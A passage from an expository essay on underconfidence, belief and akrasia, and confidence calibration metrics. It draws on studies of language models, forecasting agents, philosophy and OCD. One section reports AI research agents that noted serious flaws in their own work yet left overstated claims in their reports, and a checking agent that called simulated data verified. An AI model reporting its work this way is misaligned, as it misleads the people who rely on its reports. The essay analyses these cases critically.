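Gemma was therefore underconfident only when it faced disagreement and couldn't see its earlier answer. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by more than its overreaction to criticism lowered it. GPT-4o was underconfident after disagreement in both cases, by 0.312 with its answer hidden and 0.250 with it visible. The larger Gemma 3 27B overreacted to opposing advice even more than the 12B version, by a factor of 3.40. The researchers couldn't measure o1-preview's confidence, but it too changed its answer less often when the answer was visible.

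The Bayesian figures are calculated as if the advice were independent evidence, although the researchers told the models that the adviser had trained on the same data. The exact ratios depend on this assumption, but it can't easily explain how Gemma responded to an adviser that was right 50% of the time on two-way questions. Such an adviser is no better than a coin flip, so its disagreement is no reason to switch. Yet Gemma switched more often than not after this adviser disagreed, when its first answer was hidden, unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77.

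Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training models to please human raters may have made them too deferential. But if that were the only cause, the models should also have given too much weight to agreement, and they barely did.

### Forecasters that back away from their own analysis

In October 2025, the forecasting company FutureSearch asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. The agent noted that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that turnout in the general election had historically been 1.22 times as high, which gives 1.34 million. It then called this ratio unstable and put the chance at 25%. More than 2 million people voted. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes this and similar cases from the company's BTF-2 benchmark, and suggests that the agent backed away from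 its conclusion because it seemed too extreme.

An unstable ratio is a good reason to be less sure of the 1.34 million estimate, which is only just above the threshold. But the instability makes both a lower turnout and a much higher one more likely. Without some reason to expect a lower ratio, the agent should have ended up near 50% or a little above it.

The other cases are weaker evidence of underconfidence. The agent gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto by the end of the year, although it had described how this could happen. The Council adopted one that way on 17 November. The agent also gave a 10% chance that the United States or Venezuela would confirm direct contact between their governments, and President Trump called President Maduro on 21 November. Describing how something might happen doesn't make it likely,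 and events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. In a fourth case, the agent was 85% sure that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year. It lost about 5%, so this looks more like overconfidence.

All four come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they can't show how often it is underconfident. To find that out, researchers would have to include the forecasts where its caution helped. Schwarz couldn't rule out the same problem in agents built on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

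In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared models' confidence with their accuracy across whole tests. In this preregistered study, the models were overconfident on average but substantially underconfident on easy tests. A general instruction to be less confident would therefore improve calibration on hard questions but worsen it on easy ones.

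## Failing to act on what one believes

Underconfident agents may fail to act because they trust a sound belief too little. But an agent with the right level of confidence can also fail to act. For example, a doctor may judge that treatment should start at once but not start it. An observer has to know that she holds this belief before saying she failed to act on it, and her inaction is some evidence that she doesn't hold it.

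### Belief as disposition and belief as judgement

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that to believe something is to be disposed to do many things. In his 1949 example, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so, object when others deny it and draw conclusions from it. He will also skate warily, shudder and warn other skaters. On this view, a man who says the ice is thin but skates across it without hesitation doesn't fully believe what he says.

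People don't always show their dispositions. A skater who believes the ice is thin but doesn't warn the others may not have seen them, or may want them to fall in. An agent's failure to act on a belief therefore counts against its having that belief only if it had both an opportunity and a reason to act.

Other philosophers identify belief with sincere judgement, which is what a person accepts as true when she considers the question. On this view, she could believe something for years without ever acting on it.

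### The glass walkway

In March 2007, a glass-floored walkway opened at the Grand Canyon, about 4,000 feet above the bottom. One visitor clung to the side with one hand and to a security guard with the other. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) argues that people who willingly step onto such a walkway must believe it will hold, even if they feel terrified.

She rules out several other explanations. Frightened visitors aren't trying to fool anyone, and they aren't deceiving themselves, because they readily say that the floor is safe. They aren't gambling either, like someone who leaves an umbrella at home and hopes it won't rain. And if they had forgotten that the glass was solid, they would do more than hesitate.

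Gendler's explanation is that the visitor also has an "alief", a cluster of associations that her surroundings trigger automatically. An alief typically combines a representation, a feeling and a readiness to move. On the walkway, these are the sight of a cliff edge, fear and an urge to step back.

In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues, people watched someone pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which "sodium cyanide". They were reluctant to eat from the bottle they had labelled cyanide. In a later version the label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", and people were still reluctant. Gendler concludes that having an alief doesn't involve accepting anything as true, even in imagination.

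The walkway is not a serious problem for the dispositional view, because the visitor mostly behaves like someone who thinks the floor is safe. She says it is safe, would bet on it, and walks on it.

### Acting against professed beliefs

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel agrees that the person trembling on a glass floor believes it will hold, but he is more interested in people whose behaviour departs from their judgement in many ways at once. His example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, their good comments surprise her more than other students' do, and her bias affects her grading. She may know that she is biased in these ways and be trying to change.

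In another of his examples, Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He drives towards it anyway the next day and again the day after, and he forgets to allow extra time for the journey.

Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that these people have the belief or that they lack it. He compares them to a computer that is stable except just after printing. Its owner might call it stable to someone who wants to play games and unstable to someone who wants to print a dissertation. Similarly, someone predicting which side Juliet will take in a debate can say she believes in racial equality, while a black student deciding whether to take her class might reasonably say she doesn't.

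On Gendler's view, Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent but has racist aliefs. Gendler ties belief to judgement because judgement responds to evidence, whereas aliefs change through habit. Schwitzgebel replies that this exaggerates the difference. People who start parking in a new place soon walk towards it without thinking, so habits respond to evidence too. And Juliet's considered judgement is connected to her politics, so she might be slow to change it if the evidence went the other way.

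A third possibility is that Juliet's confidence changes with her surroundings, high in a debate and low in a classroom. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves open what she believes while mowing the lawn. She can also have a racist reaction at the moment she sincerely judges that the races are equal. In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Rowbottom defends the view against such criticisms and describes two mechanisms that could produce these shifts.

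Schwitzgebel's account is the most informative about Juliet, because under it we have to say which dispositions she has and which she lacks. But it also makes a failure to act on a belief harder to identify. If every failure to act counted heavily against having the belief, hardly anyone could hold a belief firmly and not act on it. Treating sincere speech as enough would instead mean that anyone who said the right thing counted as believing it.

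A reasonable compromise is to judge whether an agent holds a belief by behaviour other than the action in question, such as the agent's bets and the conclusions it draws. By this test, the visitor on the walkway clearly believes it is safe. Juliet's belief is more doubtful, because she keeps drawing conclusions about individual students that conflict with it.

### Practical akrasia

In practical akrasia, a person's judgement conflicts with her actions rather than, as in epistemic akrasia, with her beliefs. Suppose a doctor judges that, all things considered, she should phone a patient tonight about a worrying test result. Nothing prevents her, but she chooses to watch television instead.

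Socrates and the moral philosopher R. M. Hare both denied that this could happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out Hare's argument. He thought that judging "I ought to phone" involves telling oneself to phone, and that anyone who sincerely accepts such a command will obey it if she can. So the doctor must either be psychologically unable to phone or not really think she ought to. Perhaps she means only that most people would say she ought to.

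Some cases are like this, but it is hard to believe that all are. The philosopher J. L. Austin described taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner when there was only one for each person. He pointed out that people often give in to such temptations calmly, without losing control. Freedman similarly describes practical akrasia as a failure of control rather than an absence of it.

Donald Davidson explained in 1970 why akrasia seems impossible even though it happens. Three claims are each plausible but appear to be inconsistent:

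- If someone wants to do one thing more than another and thinks she is free to do either, then she will do the first if she intentionally does either.
- If she judges that it would be better to do one thing than another, she wants to do it more.
- People sometimes act intentionally against their better judgement.

The first two claims imply that if the doctor thinks phoning would be better, she won't intentionally watch television instead. According to the last claim, people do intentionally act against what they think would be better.

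Davidson's solution was to distinguish two kinds of judgement. "Given all the reasons I have considered, phoning is better" is conditional, because it is only about what those reasons support. "Phoning is better" is unconditional, and the principle about wanting applies only to unconditional judgements. The akratic doctor judges that phoning is better given all her reasons, but judges unconditionally that watching television is better. This is no more a contradiction than saying "the forecasts favour rain, but it won't rain". She is still irrational, because she doesn't draw the conclusion that her reasons, taken together, support.

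According to Tenenbaum, many philosophers reject the idea that a weak-willed person makes an unconditional judgement in favour of what she does. The doctor might judge without qualification that watching television is the worse choice, and still keep watching. If so, Davidson's solution doesn't cover her. A simpler answer is to weaken the principle about wanting, so that judging something to be better usually, but not always, makes people want it more. The weaker principle still explains why akrasia is puzzling, since akrasia breaks a connection that normally holds.

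### Giving up a resolution

The philosopher Richard Holton argues that weakness of will is mainly a failure to stick to one's intentions, rather than acting against one's judgement. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) explains that Holton includes only cases where the person should not have revised the intention.

Suppose a man resolves at New Year to stop smoking. At a party a week later, he persuades himself that one cigarette won't hurt and that it would be best to enjoy the evening, so he smokes. He isn't akratic, because he is doing what he now thinks best, but he is weak-willed, because he has given up his resolution too easily. His sister thinks that she ought to stop smoking but has never resolved to. She is akratic whenever she lights a cigarette, but not weak-willed, because she has no resolution to abandon. If the man had instead resolved to run every morning and stopped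 because he broke his ankle, he would be neither akratic nor weak-willed.

*What in the world is weakness of will?* reports experiments on how people ordinarily use the phrase. It concludes that neither definition is quite right and that ordinary usage depends on various factors. Stroud and Svirsky (2025), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, add that Holton became less sure that he had captured the ordinary notion.

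The two failures need different explanations. The man at the party acts on his judgement, so the fault lies in how he changed his mind. If he knows that he reasons badly about cigarettes when he wants one, he has higher-order evidence against his new conclusion, as the pilot did when she saw her altimeter, and he trusts that conclusion too much. Someone who abandons a sound resolution because she starts to doubt the reasons for it, without learning anything new, is underconfident.

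### Five causes of inaction

Suppose the evidence supports 90% confidence that a patient has an embolism. A certain treatment would do four times as much harm to a patient without an embolism as it would do good to a patient with one. If p is the doctor's credence that the patient has an embolism, she should give the treatment when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4,

which means when p is above 0.8. If she doesn't give it, there are at least five possible causes.

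| Cause | Example | Is she underconfident? |
|---|---|---|
| The belief is absent | She hasn't looked at the scan and has no view about an embolism. | No |
| She doesn't recall it | She made the diagnosis this morning, but it doesn't come to mind when she writes prescriptions. | No |
| She holds it too weakly | She is only 60% sure, although the evidence supports 90%. | Yes |
| Other aims outweigh it | This patient bleeds easily, so the harm could be 19 times the benefit, and she would need to be more than 95% sure. | No |
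| She holds it firmly, but it has no effect | She is 90% sure and judges that she should treat the patient now, but she carries on with her paperwork. | No |

If the scan were blurred and justified only 60% confidence, the doctor would be right to be 60% sure and right not to treat.

People may seem to ignore a firm belief when they are actually underconfident about something else. A doctor might be 90% sure of a diagnosis but withhold the treatment because she wrongly doubts that she can give it safely. An observer who asked only about the diagnosis would think she was ignoring her own belief. Self-deception can also look like a failure to act on a belief, but someone who has talked herself out of a belief no longer holds it.

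Ben drives towards the closed bridge mostly because he fails to recall that it is closed. Schwitzgebel thinks Ben still knows this while he is driving. He treats knowledge as a capacity, which a person can have without using, and belief as a tendency to act and think in certain ways. Most philosophers would disagree, because they think knowing something requires believing it.

Akrasia is only one of the ways a firm belief can have no effect. The visitor who trembles on the walkway isn't akratic, because she doesn't tremble on purpose.

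### Players who don't follow their own predictions

Economists can test whether people act on their beliefs by having them play games for money and asking what they expect their opponents to do. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008), Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker had people play 14 two-player games with three options per player, and state how likely their opponent was to choose each option. A player's best response is the option that would earn her the most on average if her stated beliefs were right.

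Here is an invented game of this kind, showing what one player would earn:

| Her choice | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays middle | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Centre | 20 | 40 | 90 |
| Bottom | 10 | 50 | 40 |

Suppose a player says her opponent will play left with 60% probability, middle with 30% and right with 10%. Top would earn her an average of 39, centre 33 and bottom 25, so her best response is top. But if she chose without thinking about her opponent and treated left, middle and right as equally likely, centre would look best, with an average of 50.

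On average, players failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Someone choosing at random would fail in two-thirds of them, so beliefs had some influence on choices, but much less than economic theory usually assumes. Random mistakes don't fully explain the result, because choices and beliefs were still inconsistent under a statistical model that allowed for such mistakes.

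Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suggest that people thought more about their opponents' incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing what to play. The players may not have held these beliefs when they chose, or may not have brought them to mind. But asking for beliefs mostly had no significant effect on how people played afterwards, so prompting them to form a belief wasn't enough to make them use it. Underconfidence is a poor explanation because the stated probabilities already include each player's uncertainty, and the best response takes it into account.

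### Confidence and action in obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often recognise that their compulsions are excessive but carry them out anyway. In *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues (2017) tested whether patients' actions were similarly disconnected from their confidence in a simple learning task. Participants placed a bucket on the edge of a circle to catch particles flying out from the centre, and rated how confident they were of catching each one. The particles landed around one point for a while, then that point suddenly moved.

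A participant who has seen many particles land in the same area should be fairly confident and should hardly react to a single miss. For example, if nine particles have landed at an average of 100 degrees and the tenth lands at 120, the new average is only 102. Moving the bucket all the way to 120 would make sense only if the landing point had probably changed.

The patients' confidence rose and fell with the evidence, as it did in people without the disorder. But the patients mostly disregarded what they had learned when they moved the bucket, and they moved it too much in response to recent misses. Vaghi and colleagues concluded that the patients had an accurate picture of their environment but didn't use it to guide their behaviour. This looks like a firm belief that lacks its normal effect on behaviour rather than underconfidence.

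Later studies have given mixed results. *Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity* (2020) used the same task with 437 people online. It also found a weaker link between confidence and action in more compulsive people, but their confidence was too high and responded poorly to evidence.

*Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (2025) found no such weakening of the link and cites two studies of fairly small patient groups that didn't find one either. However, it used a different kind of task and may have had too few participants to detect the effect.

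The studies may disagree partly because they tested different people. Hoven, Rouault and colleagues (2023) note in *Differences in metacognitive functioning between obsessive–compulsive disorder patients and highly compulsive individuals* that patients have tended to be less confident than healthy people, while people in the general population with more compulsive symptoms have been either more confident or no different.

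A competing explanation attributes compulsions to underconfidence. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* (Rigoux, Stephan and Petzschner, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a person needs only one faulty belief to start and maintain compulsive behaviour. She lacks confidence that her actions to prevent harm work. Someone who has just locked her door but doubts that it worked will go back and lock it again. She is acting on her beliefs, but she trusts her own action too little.

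The bucket task can't rule out this explanation for compulsions in everyday life, because participants rated their confidence in a prediction, not in whether a precaution had worked. Vaghi and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that people's actions can fail to match their confidence, but it is weaker evidence that this mismatch causes compulsions.

### AI agents that find a flaw and leave it in

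AI agents often write down what they are doing and why, so researchers can compare the agents' assessments with their actions. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI systems 100 research tasks based on published science. Each system had to plan a study, find sources, run the analysis, write a report and review its own work.

Each system combined a model with a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and run code. Six paired Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other two paired Codex with GPT-5 mini and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

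In 660 of the 800 runs, or 82.5%, the agent identified a serious flaw while reviewing its work and didn't correct it. This was the most common of the 45 kinds of failure in the study.

One agent compared a simple method of forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems with a neural network, and reported that the simple method's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network explained only about 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% was typical. In its review, the agent wrote that the neural network baseline was "almost certainly broken" and the main finding "uninterpretable", but it left the 22.4% figure in the opening of the abstract.

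Claude Opus 4.8 did something similar in a chemistry task. It noted that its control result was exactly zero because of how it had set up the simulation, which made its main comparison partly circular. It also noted that individual energy estimates varied by about 9 kilocalories per mole, far more than the difference of 2 it reported. It still presented this difference as "robust".

These agents had recorded the problem, so they hadn't overlooked it. Their headlines were more confident than their own reviews justified, so they weren't underconfident either. Fei and colleagues point out that a self-review is just more text, and that nothing in these systems required the agents to change the report in response. They suggest that a system could withhold a report until the agent had changed either the result or the claim, but they didn't test this.

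It is less clear that the agents believed what they wrote in their reviews. The review form had a space for the weakest point of their work, and an agent could fill it in without treating the problem as serious. The evidence of belief would be stronger if an agent also relied on its criticism elsewhere, for example by refusing to build on the flawed result in a later step.

An agent may also have a reason for leaving a problem alone. In a task made up of six problems, one agent's average score was −2.03, mainly because it had scored −12.1 on one of them. It identified that score as its main weakness, tried once more to improve it, and then spent its remaining effort on a problem where it was already doing well. This raised the average by only 0.07, whereas halving the −12.1 would have raised it by about 1. Fei and colleagues consider this misplaced effort. But the agent had also written that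 the data limited its result on the low-scoring problem, so it may have thought that more work wouldn't help.

The 82.5% figure is uncertain. An AI judge based on Claude Opus 5 classified the failures, and its instructions called for 25 to 40 separate issues in a typical run, which may have encouraged it to find fault. The researchers compared its labels with those of human experts on 50 runs. Across all kinds of failure, about 85% of the failures it reported matched the experts' labels, and it found about 81% of those the experts had labelled. The researchers didn't report its accuracy for uncorrected flaws specifically, and they say failures of this general type are harder to judge.

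The runs also had fixed limits on time and computing, and some agents may have had little left when they found the flaw. A shortage would excuse an agent for not repeating an experiment, but not for leaving an unqualified claim in the abstract.

Fei and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the models, not the harnesses, because all eight systems showed the same patterns. Their design can't establish this, because six of the systems shared a harness and no model ran in more than one harness.

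### Contrary evidence in failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, looking for evidence the agents could have used to avoid failing. The runs came from collections published in 2025: 29 from Magentic-One, 59 from CaptainAgent, and 7 from a mixed set of other runs. Most of the tasks involved answering questions.

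In 68 runs, evidence contradicted the agents' mistake before they failed. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on as before. For example, one agent whose job was to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs.

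The 41 runs don't show that agents failed to act on what they believed, because an agent that never mentions a piece of evidence may not have formed any belief about it, or may have lost track of it. The 19 runs (20% of the sample) in which an agent acknowledged the evidence are closer to cases of an agent not acting on a belief.

Even when agents responded to a problem, they often changed their next step but not the belief that had caused the problem. Magentic-One has a coordinating agent that records progress and can notice when the team is stuck in a loop. It would then make a new plan based on the same false assumption, and the team would get stuck again. Agents responded in 34 of the 95 runs, for example by making a new plan or trying again, but none of these responses fully removed the error.

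That last result is weak evidence of how well agents usually correct themselves, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. For each run, they recorded the earliest mistake whose effects lasted until the failure, which excluded any mistake the agents had fully corrected. Suppose agents encounter contrary evidence in 1,000 runs, use it to succeed in 800, and ignore it and fail in 200. A study of only the failures would find that they ignored the evidence every time. Wang and colleagues also found errors that the agents had repaired before failing for another reason.

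Claude annotated all 95 runs, and no human checked how reliable its labels were. In 52 of the 88 runs where a comparison was possible, it placed the start of the problem within one step of the mistake that human annotators had called decisive. But this comparison doesn't test whether Claude correctly judged which evidence the agents had ignored.

The systems are also older than those in Fei and colleagues' study, and some of the failures had little to do with reasoning. In 55% of the Magentic-One runs, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The agents might have used the evidence if those runs had continued.

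## Measuring confidence against known answers

Many findings come from asking an agent questions with known answers and comparing its confidence with its accuracy. Researchers can make this comparison in several ways, which sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent.

### Calibration curves

To draw a calibration curve, a researcher sorts an agent's answers into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. For each bin, she plots the proportion of correct answers on the vertical axis against the average confidence on the horizontal axis. If the agent is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

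The simplest summary is the signed error, average confidence minus accuracy. Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, a signed error of +9 points.

An agent can have a signed error of zero and still be badly calibrated, because overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by ignoring the sign of each gap:

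ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

But ECE doesn't show whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out. Suppose three agents each answer 200 questions, and each is 60% sure of 100 answers and 90% sure of the other 100.

| Agent | Accuracy when 60% sure | Accuracy when 90% sure | Signed error | ECE |
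|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 50% | 80% | +10 points | 10 points |
| Underconfident | 70% | 100% | −10 points | 10 points |
| Mixed | 70% | 80% | 0 | 10 points |

All three agents have the same ECE, although the first should be less confident and the second more confident. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows how to split the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which would each be 5 points for the mixed agent.

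In practice the two kinds of error may not often cancel. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) found that most of the models it tested erred in the same direction on nearly all their predictions, so their signed and unsigned errors were about the same size. (It subtracts confidence from accuracy, so its positive numbers mean underconfidence.)

### The Brier score

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) is about grading weather forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An agent that is 90% confident scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong.

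Suppose three people each get 75 out of 100 questions right. Ida says she is 90% sure of every answer, and Joan says 75%. Kit says she is 100% sure of 50 answers, all of which are right, and 50% sure of the other 50, half of which are right.

| Person | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.21 |
| Joan | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Kit | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

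The calibration part is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, averaged over all the answers. Ida's gap is always 0.15, so her calibration part is 0.15² = 0.0225, which is exactly how much worse she does than Joan. The refinement part is accuracy × (1 − accuracy) at each level of confidence, also averaged over all the answers. For Joan this is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. For Kit it is 0 on the first 50 questions and 0.25 on the rest, which averages 0.125.

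Joan and Kit are both perfectly calibrated, but Kit's confidence is much more useful. Someone who wanted to check the doubtful answers could skip 50 of Kit's but none of Joan's.

The refinement part also depends on how often a person is right. Someone who gets 95% of an easy quiz right and always states 95% confidence scores 0.0475, much better than Kit's score, even though she is equally confident in her right and wrong answers. Brier scores are therefore hard to compare across sets of questions.

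### Discrimination

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the type 2 ROC curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Ida and Joan always produce ties, so their AUC is 0.5, the same as for someone whose confidence is random. All of Kit's wrong answers have 50% confidence. Two-thirds of her right answers have 100% and the rest tie, so her AUC is

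(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.83.

Good discrimination doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes someone who says she is 100% confident whenever she is right and 99% confident whenever she is wrong. Her AUC is 1, the maximum, but a listener who took the 99% literally would trust all her mistakes.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, gives an example in which expected calibration error (ECE) gives a better score to the less useful of two models. The first model always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0. The second is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.16, yet its confidence identifies every mistake. The second model has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.074 compared with 0.09 for the first.

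### Making honesty pay

A scoring rule is proper if an agent can expect its best score by reporting its real credence. The Brier score is proper. If a person's credence is p and she reports r, her expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when r = p. If she is 70% sure, she can expect to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by saying 100%.

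Without the squaring, she would do better to exaggerate. If her score were just the distance between her report and the outcome, she could expect 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. The payments in Bröder and colleagues' word-recall experiments had the same flaw. Marking answers only as right or wrong is worse, because it gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that tests marked this way reward language models for guessing.

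When researchers pay people according to the Brier score, honest reports maximise average earnings, but a cautious person may report closer to 50% to avoid a large loss. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* solves this in theory by paying a fixed prize if a person's error is smaller than a random number. Suppose the error is the squared difference between her stated probability and the outcome (1 if she is right, 0 if she is wrong), and the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who is 70% sure then has a 79% chance of the prize if she says 70%, a 75% chance if she says 50%, and a 70% chance if she says 100%. Only two payments are possible, so anyone who prefers the larger one should report her true confidence, however she feels about risk.

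Contrary to the theory, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that telling participants how this rule worked made their reports *less* truthful and pulled them towards the middle of the scale. An earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reported error rates above 40% when participants had full information about the incentives. Only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. They were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives. The pull towards the middle could hide overconfidence, since a person who is 95% sure but reports 80% will look well calibrated if she is right 80% of the time.

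Asking people what they believe without paying them may sometimes work as well as paid methods. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several paid methods with unpaid questions in an online experiment and found that the theoretical advantages of the paid methods didn't always produce better data (*Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*).

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

People's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones better on easier tasks, so AUC is a poor way to compare people whose accuracy differs. Suppose someone has to say which of two patterns she has just seen, and her confidence reflects all the evidence she has. Under a standard model of perception, her AUC will be about 0.66 if she is right 69% of the time. If clearer pictures raise her accuracy to 84%, her AUC will rise to about 0.80, even though she is no better at judging her own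 perception.

The model comes from signal detection theory. Each picture gives her some amount of evidence for B, which varies randomly, and she answers "B" when the evidence exceeds a cutoff. The evidence follows one bell curve when the picture shows A and another when it shows B. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well she can do the task:

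d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often she answers "B" when the picture shows B, and the false-alarm rate is how often she answers "B" when it shows A. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If the rates are 84% and 16%, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

Meta-d′ applies the same idea to her confidence ratings. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, who uses all the evidence they have, would need to produce her ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. If her d′ is 2 but her ratings match those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, her M-ratio is 0.75. An M-ratio of 1 would mean that her ratings were as informative as the model allows.

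Servajean and Servajean measured this in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, using at least 10,000 sentences for each of three tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the". Their M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90. AUC mostly followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Mistral had a higher M-ratio on the speech task than DeepSeek had on the positive-or-negative task, but a lower AUC, because the speech task was harder for Mistral than the positive-or-negative task was for DeepSeek.

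### How well the M-ratio works

In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on six large datasets from people doing two-choice perceptual tasks. To check the measures were valid, he altered a few confidence ratings so that they matched accuracy less well, and all 17 scores fell as they should.

He then compared each measure on the easiest and hardest versions of the tasks. AUC was higher on the easiest versions by an average of 2.29 standard deviations, and meta-d′ by 2.47. The M-ratio was lower by only 0.18, so it removes most of the influence of task performance and slightly overcorrects. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′, instead of dividing by it as the M-ratio does, overcorrected more, by 0.58. The M-ratio rose a little when people used the upper end of the confidence scale more.

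A more serious weakness is that a person's M-ratio varies from day to day. With 400 trials a day, its reliability across days was 0.42, where 1 is perfect, and with 50 trials it was 0.16. These figures come from one group of 70 people, but *Measuring metacognitive performance* also found poor reliability. A study that finds no link between people's M-ratios and, say, their political views may therefore have measured the M-ratio too imprecisely to detect one.

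*Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* found that the M-ratio also depends on how cautiously people respond, so two groups' M-ratios may differ only because one group answered faster.

Rahnev concludes that no other measure is clearly better than the M-ratio and that it remains a good default. He recommends at least 100 trials per person, or 400 for comparing individuals. He warns that an M-ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that information was lost between the decision and the confidence rating, although *Metacognition in LLMs* suggests it does. A cutoff that drifts during the task or a mixture of easy and hard trials can also move the ratio away from 1.

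The M-ratio also assumes a choice between two options, which most questions put to language models don't offer. Researchers sometimes work around this by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options. Cacioli objects that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the ratio close to 1 however well the model's confidence tracks its correctness. He instead measures how much knowing a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether it is right, as a share of the total uncertainty. This measure also works for open-ended questions. On a set of trivia questions, four models with about 8 billion parameters scored between 0.15 and 0.30, and the most accurate of them, Gemma 2, scored lowest.

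### Which questions, and who marks them

The hard-easy effect means that a researcher can make almost any agent look overconfident by choosing hard questions, or underconfident by choosing easy ones. In one test, Michael and colleagues could vary the difficulty precisely. They told a model a person's sex and minimum age, then asked it to guess the person's age at death and estimate the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables gave the true probability. On average, the models gave their guesses a 34.2% chance of being within one year, when the true figure was 9.6%, and an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years, when the true figure was 92.0%. A single number for these models' overconfidence would depend mostly on how many hard and easy questions the researchers asked.

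Good calibration overall can also hide poor calibration on particular subjects. Suppose someone is always 80% confident, and is right 90% of the time about history and 70% of the time about geography. If a test has equal numbers of history and geography questions, her ECE is zero, but she is 10 points underconfident about history and 10 points overconfident about geography. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) found this pattern in language models, whose overall ECE was lower than their ECE in most individual subjects. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on questions rooted in particular languages and cultures. When they reported more than 90% confidence, most were right only 20–50% of the time, which a test on more familiar material might not have revealed.

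Researchers can also change a test's difficulty by accident. To compare all 11 models on the same questions, Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form. This cut one set of logic problems from 230 to 86. If models were more likely to run out of space or garble their answers on the hardest problems, the remaining problems were easier than the original set.

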